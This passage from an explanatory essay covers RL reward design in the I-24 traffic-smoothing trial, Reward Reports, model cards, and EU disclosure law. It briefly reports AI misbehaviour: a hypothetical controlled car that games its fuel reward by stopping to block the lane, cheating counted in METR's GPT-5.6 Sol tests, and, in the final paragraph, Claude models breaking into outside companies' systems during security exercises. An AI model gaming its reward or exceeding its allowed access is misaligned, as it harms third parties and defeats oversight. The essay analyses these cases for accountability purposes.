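This made training fast and gave the agent a stable environment, but it left out an obvious reaction to large gaps, which is that other drivers cut in. If a controlled car leaves a 60-meter gap and a 5-meter car moves into the middle, about 27 meters remain between them. If the controlled car then drives 2 meters per second slower than the new car, it would need about 16 seconds to restore the 60-meter gap, and another driver could cut in before then.

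The researchers tested the finished policy with several controlled cars among 200, both with and without lane changes. The table gives the improvement in miles per gallon across all the cars:

| Recorded traffic | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4%, lane changes | 10%, no lane changes | 10%, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Fifth recording, mixed speeds | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
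| Heavy stop-and-go | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |
| Average of all six recordings | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |

Cut-ins halved the benefit in one case but raised it in calmer traffic. The simulated highway carried the most cars when human drivers could fill the gaps, because they used road that would otherwise have been empty. Allowing larger gaps saved more fuel but usually reduced how many cars got through. The 15.4% result is an increase in miles per gallon, which means about 13% less fuel per mile, not the reduction of over 15% in energy use that Lichtlé and colleagues describe.

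They suggest multi-agent RL as a next step, to make the cars robust to one another and perhaps teach them to cooperate. That would bring a new difficulty, because each controlled car's reward would partly depend on how well other controlled cars drove. If one car in ten were controlled, two of the 24 cars behind each controlled car would also be controlled.

### What happened on the highway?

During the trial, 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle along four miles of I-24. The team hired more than 150 drivers and told them to switch on the controller whenever they were in their assigned lanes. On November 16, the controllers were on only 38% of the time. The next day they were on 78% of the time, because drivers had become more comfortable with the automation and traffic information reached the cars more reliably.

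The fleet didn't eliminate the waves, and the researchers hadn't expected it to with so few controlled cars. Lee and colleagues describe some suggestive episodes. Around 7 a.m. on the first day, a wave weakened as it passed two cars with active controllers, grew as it passed four with inactive controllers, and weakened again as it passed several with active ones. Later that morning, an area of high fuel use coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were inactive. The researchers found no similarly large area of high fuel use on the second day.

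This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers picked the episodes afterward, and traffic differs from day to day. Drivers may also have switched off the controllers because traffic was already bad, which would produce the same pattern even if the controllers did nothing. Lee and colleagues say only that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution", and they give no figure for the fleet's fuel savings. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024), an article on the RL controllers, also discusses flow-smoothing benefits in simulation and deployment.

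Any estimate of the saving also depends on how the researchers calculate fuel use. The project aimed to improve efficiency by at least 10%, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) warns that the project's evaluation relies heavily on the accuracy of its energy models. On flat roads, these simplified models came within 4% of the detailed software they were based on, but the cameras on I-24 covered a climb where fuel use rose noticeably.

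One of the clearest results from the trial came from a controller that didn't use RL. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller, driving in one of the four lanes, reduced swings in speed and speed differences between vehicles. The basic method can therefore work in real traffic, but the trial doesn't establish that a learned policy works better than a hand-designed one.

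### Keeping the learned policy within limits

The policy on the 97 cars controlled them through the factory cruise control. A small computer imitated button presses, and the factory system operated the brakes and throttle, keeping its own rules for following other cars and handling cut-ins. Uber, by contrast, had disabled Volvo's emergency braking on the car that crashed in Tempe.

Controlling acceleration directly would have been more precise, but the software would have had to override all the car's own acceleration commands, including those from its safety systems, so the team would have needed to add its own protection against rear-end collisions. Most cars in the fleet also blocked outside acceleration commands, so the manufacturer's design again limited the team's options.

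The team also limited the speed setting. It could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and always had to be between 20 and 73 mph. When the average was below 15 mph, the first rule prevented settings above 20 mph and the second prevented settings below it, so the setting was 20 mph whatever the policy chose. In the slowest part of a wave, the policy could therefore choose only among three following gaps, of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds.

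Google's data centers are an easier place to impose such limits. Gilbert and colleagues mention that Google uses trained models' predictions to adjust equipment settings and distribute load. DeepMind said in 2018 that the cooling software took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and looked for settings that would use less energy. The local control system checked each choice against safety limits before acting on it. The operators deliberately kept the software within a narrow range, which reduced the energy savings, but they still averaged about 30%.

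A cooling plant's controller has to handle changing weather and computing loads, but it doesn't have to deal with drivers who change lanes when a gap opens, as the I-24 controller did. One company also owns the plant's sensors, equipment and building, so its engineers can add a missing measurement or state a limit as a temperature. On I-24, the people most affected were drivers whom the team didn't control and who hadn't chosen to take part.

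Newer highway projects use learned policies to set speed limits instead of controlling cars. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) concern systems in which several RL agents set the limits. These systems don't need a fleet of special cars, and they are designed for multiple agents from the start. But a speed limit applies to every driver on that stretch of road, so a bad policy could affect many more people. Even a good policy still depends on drivers obeying the limits.

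### How one choice changes another

A longer horizon can make a flaw in the reward worth exploiting. Suppose the designers of the simulated controller had left out both gap terms and the program that closes large gaps. A car traveling at 10 meters per second could stop by braking at 1 m/s² for ten seconds, for a total acceleration penalty of 0.2. If the fuel penalty were 0.02 per second while moving and 0.005 while idling, stopping would then reduce it by 0.015 per second. In a 10-second episode, the car would stop only as the episode ended, too late to offset the braking penalty. In a 50-second episode, it would reduce its fuel penalty by 0.6 after stopping, so the best policy would be to block the lane. The parked cars in Pan and colleagues' merging simulation had the same effect, but here the designer could cause it by changing only the horizon.

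Missing information can make other agents' behavior look random. Suppose a human driver has a 50% chance of braking in the next ten seconds and a controlled car has a 10% chance, but the policy can't tell which kind of car is ahead. When 4% of cars are controlled, the chance that the car ahead will brake is 48%. If half of cars were controlled, it would fall to 30%. A policy trained when the share was 4% would still leave room for the more frequent braking it was trained on. Telling the policy which cars were controlled would solve part of the problem without changing the reward or the training method.

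The remedies interact too. The cap on large gaps keeps the car from exploiting the fuel reward, but it also limits how large a wave the car can absorb. The factory cruise control makes it safer to leave the distance to the car ahead out of the policy's inputs, but it also gives the policy less influence over traffic. A designer who tested each choice separately could miss both effects.

### What a Reward Report could have recorded

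The appendix to Gilbert and colleagues' paper includes a Reward Report on Project Flow, Berkeley software that connects traffic simulators to RL. Some of the researchers behind Flow used it to train a controller that reproduced the Arizona result in simulation, and later worked on the I-24 trial. Pan and colleagues also used Flow for their merging experiment. A Reward Report that stated the experiment's true goal could have prompted a check for stranded cars.

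A report on a simulated system can record its assumptions, but it can't show how real drivers will respond. For I-24, a similar report could have begun by stating that episodes lasted 50 seconds, the reward didn't include travel time, and the team trained without lane changes. It could also have explained that the team used traffic volume to choose among controllers, which isn't apparent from the reward.

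An update after November 16 would have been at least as useful. The simulations assumed that every controlled car used its controller all the time, but on that day the real controllers were off 62% of the time. At that rate, if the fleet made up 4% of traffic, cars with active controllers would have made up only about 1.5% on average, well below the shares that Lichtlé and colleagues tested.

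## Can documentation and law keep these choices in check?

Gilbert and colleagues' main remedy is the Reward Report, a document that designers write before deployment and keep revising afterward. In their white paper, they call these reports "design receipts" because people harmed by a system could use them to trace the harm to a particular design choice. That can work only if designers know the answers to a report's questions and have a reason to record them truthfully.

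### What goes into a Reward Report?

The template that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2023 has six parts:

| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when its reward function is in use, whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | The goal and planning horizon, what the reward includes, what they monitor without rewarding, known failures |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whose interests it affects, how people can contest its decisions |
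| Implementation | How they built the reward, what the system observes and does, the algorithm, the data |
| Evaluation | Tests before release, how well those tests predict real behavior, the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | When they will revise the report, which events call for an earlier revision, and a changelog |

The changelog records what the designers changed, when, why, and what they learned. Suppose the video app's company lengthens the planning horizon from an evening to a month, and complaints about repetitive videos double two weeks later. An investigator could use the changelog to find the date of the change, the reason for it and what the designers expected to happen. In the fictional history accompanying the Project Flow report, officials use the changelog to trace diesel vehicles on residential streets back to a traffic controller.

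Two older kinds of document, model cards and datasheets, inspired the template. A model card describes a trained model's intended use, test results and known ethical problems. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents and collection. The white paper describes both as written after the fact, whereas a Reward Report covers the optimization problem and starts before deployment. For example, a model card might show that a chatbot gave safe answers in 97% of tests without recording that users' thumbs-ups had just become 20% of its reward. A new card after each update could show the share of safe answers falling, but not why.

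Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, argue that model cards work poorly for systems with many parts. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 combined a language model with several classifiers, including one meant to identify hostile users. Separate cards for each part would not explain a failure of the whole system, because each part's performance depended on the others and on user feedback.

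The template has questions about the horizon, the reward, and the observations and actions, but none about other learning agents. A company selling pricing software could therefore fill in every field without mentioning that its customers' rivals also use software that learns.

### What did the reports on real systems contain?

The best of the published examples is about MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. The report gives the exact formula for ranking films:

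$$0.9 \cdot \text{rank}(\hat r) + 0.1 \cdot \text{rank}(p)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the user's predicted rating of a film and $p$ is the number of ratings the film received in the past 10 days. Each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Suppose film A has ranks of 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.20 for popularity, while film B has 0.90 for both. A scores 0.875 and B scores 0.90, so B comes first. Before version 4.0 the formula had no popularity term, so A would have come first.

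The MovieLens report also gives the planning horizon as one step and states that the site's data can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes. One reason is that the site records when someone rates a film, not when they watched it. An auditor would want to know all this. But Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from a published history of an academic project, whose researchers had far less to hide than a company would.

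The report on BlenderBot 3 was a harder test. Meta released the chatbot in August 2022 and planned to improve it with feedback from the people who used it. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report from public documents and correspondence with Meta's designers. They could describe the training data and tests in detail. For example, paid testers rated BlenderBot 3 as knowledgeable 46.4% of the time, compared with 22.9% for its predecessor. On the reward and on future changes, they had much less to report:

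| Question | Answer in the report |
|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Three possible goals, with their priority still open |
| What is the planning horizon? | Not stated |
| How does Meta measure the reward and observations? | Blank |
| Which engineering tricks matter most? | Blank |
| How often will Meta retrain the model? | Not public |
| What would trigger a new report? | Perhaps a major scandal, but Meta had specified nothing |
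| How can users contest a reply? | Vote it down and leave feedback |
| What has changed since release? | Nothing as of January 2023 |

The most useful answer in the template concerns the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it exposes a weakness in the reward. Users approved of about 4% of replies and marked 1.15% as off topic. Gilbert and colleagues point out that people may react only to unusually good or bad replies. The feedback, which Meta intended to use for training, could then make the chatbot look much better than it was.

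The blank fields are also informative, but ambiguous. Meta's designers may have known the answers and kept them private, or they may never have settled the questions, and a regulator would treat these two cases very differently.

### Has anyone adopted Reward Reports?

No company or regulator appears to have announced that it uses Gilbert and colleagues' reporting format. Their 2022 workshop paper included three example reports, and the 2023 version had four, on BlenderBot 3, MovieLens, Project Flow and the game-playing program MuZero. In January 2026, the project's website named no company or regulator that used the format. It was still advertising for an intern, and its team page included Lambert's plans for the summer of 2021. The project's public GitHub repository accepts contributions and may hold more reports.

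Lambert writes in Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* that some of the most influential RL systems belong to private companies that are largely unregulated, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public". But the BlenderBot 3 report shows that the public can do little alone. The researchers couldn't fill in the template even though Meta had released the language model and answered their questions.

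Other researchers have since built on model cards to propose documents with overlapping aims. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a "policy card" that describes what a policy optimizes, where it is valid, which constraints it respects and how it should fail safely. On its maturity scale, a system needs a policy card, along with logs from running in the background without controlling anything, to reach the stage just below limited deployment. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes preserving records of an agent's completed runs and the rules for scoring them. Such records would help when a score depends on how evaluators count cheating, as it did in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

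AI developers sometimes publish similar information without a template. OpenAI's account of the failed GPT-4o update includes much of what a changelog entry should contain, but OpenAI published it after the failure and didn't give the weights of its reward signals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference selection, but readers can't tell from that mention alone how much human choices count in the reward.

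Readers of a system card could look for four facts: how many steps a training episode lasts, how much weight each reward term has, what the model can observe and do in its training environments, and which other agents are learning there. *Kimi K2.5* partly provides the fourth by reporting that its developers froze the sub-agents.

### Which laws did the white paper have in mind?

The white paper matches each type of feedback with a branch of law, mostly using American examples. Reward Reports would supply the evidence.

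Antitrust law, which limits companies' power over markets, is the relevant law for control feedback. Under the "rule of reason", American courts weigh a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. A Reward Report would describe the alternative designs a company had considered. If a robotaxi company could have built a system that worked well with other road users but chose one that excluded them, a court could ask why. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that authorities could treat a dominant fleet as a common carrier, which must serve everyone fairly, or inspect its sensor inputs to check that they don't leave anyone out. These remedies offer little protection from a small company's car that can't detect pedestrians.

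Behavioral feedback raises questions of liability law, which determines who pays for harm. In one of the white paper's examples, a fleet learns to exploit the traffic signals in a residential neighborhood and disrupts everyone else's journeys. The designers might be at fault for not documenting the behavior, the city planners for approving the fleet despite a documented risk, or the fleet's managers for hiding the documents. Successive Reward Reports would help a court establish who knew what, and when. They would also make harm easier to foresee, and negligence usually depends on whether a careful company could have anticipated the harm.

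The risk of liability gives companies a reason not to write honest reports voluntarily. Suppose a change to the reward would cost \$300,000 and remove a 5% chance of \$10 million in harm. The expected harm is \$500,000, more than the cost of the change, so a company that recorded the risk and did nothing would look negligent. A company that never investigated could argue that it had no way of knowing about the risk. Courts can hold it responsible for what it should have known, but the victim then has to prove what a careful company would have found. Gilbert and colleagues expect greater transparency to shift liability toward producers, which helps victims but makes companies less likely to adopt the reports voluntarily.

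The white paper pairs exogenous feedback with administrative law, which governs how public agencies use their powers and justify their decisions. It imagines an RL system that advises a government on when to close businesses during a pandemic, where officials wouldn't understand the technical choices and the vendor wouldn't understand the public judgments involved. Gilbert and colleagues draw on Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz's 2019 proposal that constitutional limits should apply to such systems as if they were part of the government. Courts would ask whether the vendor performs a traditional and exclusive function of government, whether the state pushed it to act, or whether public and private roles are deeply entangled. A Reward Report would record which public functions the designers took over and what officials had told them to do.

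That approach works only when a government is involved. If a video app leads filmmakers to produce angrier videos, the effect is exogenous feedback, but the approach doesn't apply because the app isn't performing a public function.

The white paper's legal table has no row for "inappropriate flow", the risk the paper links to the planning horizon. Data-protection law would be the obvious law to list there. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally prohibits companies from collecting personal data for one purpose and using it for an incompatible one. It could stop a video app from using school records to predict who will still be watching next year. It wouldn't help when a planning horizon causes harm without misusing personal data, as with the car that crawls along to save fuel.

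### What must companies disclose in the European Union?

European lawmakers have made some of this documentation compulsory:

| Law | What companies must provide | Who receives it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including the optimization goal | Authorities | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Similar documentation of the model and its training | Authorities, on request | Since August 2025 |
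| Digital Services Act | A recommender's main parameters | The public | Since 2023 for the largest platforms and 2024 for others |
| Product Liability Directive | Relevant evidence, if a court orders it | The injured person | To products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |

Annex IV of the AI Act comes closest to a Reward Report. The provider of a high-risk system must document the system's key design choices and the reasons for them, "what the system is designed to optimise for", why its performance metrics are appropriate, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and relevant changes during the system's life. The annex doesn't name the planning horizon, so a provider could write that its traffic controller saves fuel without mentioning that each training episode lasted 50 seconds.

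These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the law will not take full effect until 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she might not welcome longer reports.

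Even once the rules apply, many of the systems discussed so far will fall outside them. The high-risk list includes safety components for managing road traffic and electricity supply, which could cover some traffic and grid controllers. It doesn't include video recommenders in general, and most vehicles come under separate approval rules. Developers of general-purpose language models already have to document what their models optimize for, but the public has no right to see that documentation.

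The Digital Services Act does require platforms to disclose publicly, in their terms and conditions, which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. A company could write that it recommends videos mainly based on what people watch, like and share, because these actions best reflect their interests. That statement could be true whether the app was trained to maximize viewing of the next video or visits over a year.

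The largest platforms have stricter duties. They must assess the systemic risks of their recommenders at least once a year and explain the systems' design, logic and testing to the European Commission on request. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok are based partly on the duty to assess risks. Fines for breaching these duties can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not negligence. Once the person has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Under the directive's recitals, this evidence can include new documents compiled from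 information the company already has, which weakens the incentive to keep no records.

When judging whether a product was defective, courts must also consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A company can generally defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which is much harder than showing that its own engineers hadn't noticed it. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It could therefore apply to a crash or to serious psychological harm from a chatbot, but not to excess rent a tenant paid because of pricing software.

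### Does compulsory paperwork change what designers do?

Earlier schemes have a discouraging record. Mehta and colleagues studied environmental impact statements, which US agencies have had to write for major projects since 1970. Because officials assessed effects piece by piece, the statements often became justifications for projects instead of a way to hold anyone accountable. The process did open agencies to outsiders by requiring them to respond to every public comment. Responding can take a lot of staff time, as one 2020 project drew about 59,000 comments.

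Canada's algorithmic impact assessment has a different weakness, which is that it includes yes-or-no questions with no room for explanation. Mehta and colleagues found these in a completed assessment of a tool for reading employee reviews, where one question was whether the stakes were "very high". They warn that such a form can become a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". China's filing system has companies explain their algorithms in short written answers, but the answers can be vague. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment examined the social network Weibo's filing on its "hot search" list and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the filing's contents.

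The evidence on model cards comes mostly from Hugging Face. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 21,902 of the site's 55,280 models, about 40%, had a card with anything in it in July 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 cards and found that most models with substantial downloads had one. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and were least likely to complete the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. A study reviewed in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that developers documented ethical issues selectively. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites another study that found a gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance others got.

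*What's documented in AI?* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding the cards was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads. This gives developers a commercial reason to document their models, but downloads don't measure safety. None of these studies shows that writing a card led a developer to change a risky design.

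Specific questions would make box-ticking harder than general ones such as "Have you considered long-term effects?", which developers can simply answer with a yes. For example, if developers had to state how many seconds an episode lasts and how much each reward term weighs, an inspector could compare their answers with the code.

Companies will object that such answers are trade secrets. Publishing them can also expose the system to manipulation. If a film studio knew the MovieLens formula, it could organize a burst of ratings in a film's release week. Raising the film's popularity rank from 0.20 to 0.90 would add 0.07 to its score for every user, as much as raising its predicted-rating rank by about 0.08. Confidential filing with a regulator, as under the AI Act, avoids most of this problem but shuts out the civil-society groups that Gilbert and colleagues hoped would use the reports. A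 reasonable compromise would be to publish the planning horizon and the list of reward terms but disclose the weights only to regulators.

Gilbert and colleagues accept that documentation can't cover effects nobody foresees, so they rely on regular updates, with triggers such as a safety metric crossing a threshold. But updates help only if someone measures the relevant effect, and MovieLens had no data that could reveal a change in tastes. Mehta and colleagues concede that Reward Reports don't track a system's performance over time. They propose sorting users' complaints by standard measures, such as the seven in a language-model benchmark called HELM, and using the results to revise each report. HELM's measures include accuracy, bias and toxicity, but a recommender could do well on all seven while slowly changing what people enjoy.

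The original proposal also has no penalty for a bad report. As a long-term answer, Gilbert and colleagues propose certification, which would require systems in safety-critical fields to get approval before operating. The AI Act's fines are a more immediate answer. They can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of high-risk systems that don't meet their obligations, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. However, lawmakers have postponed some of the Act's rules, including those obligations for high-risk systems.

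Penalties can deter lies and omissions, but a careful, honest report can still be wrong. In security exercises, Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. A report written before the exercises would probably have repeated the mistaken claim that the models had no internet access. An inspector could have found the mistake by trying to open a website from inside the test environment.
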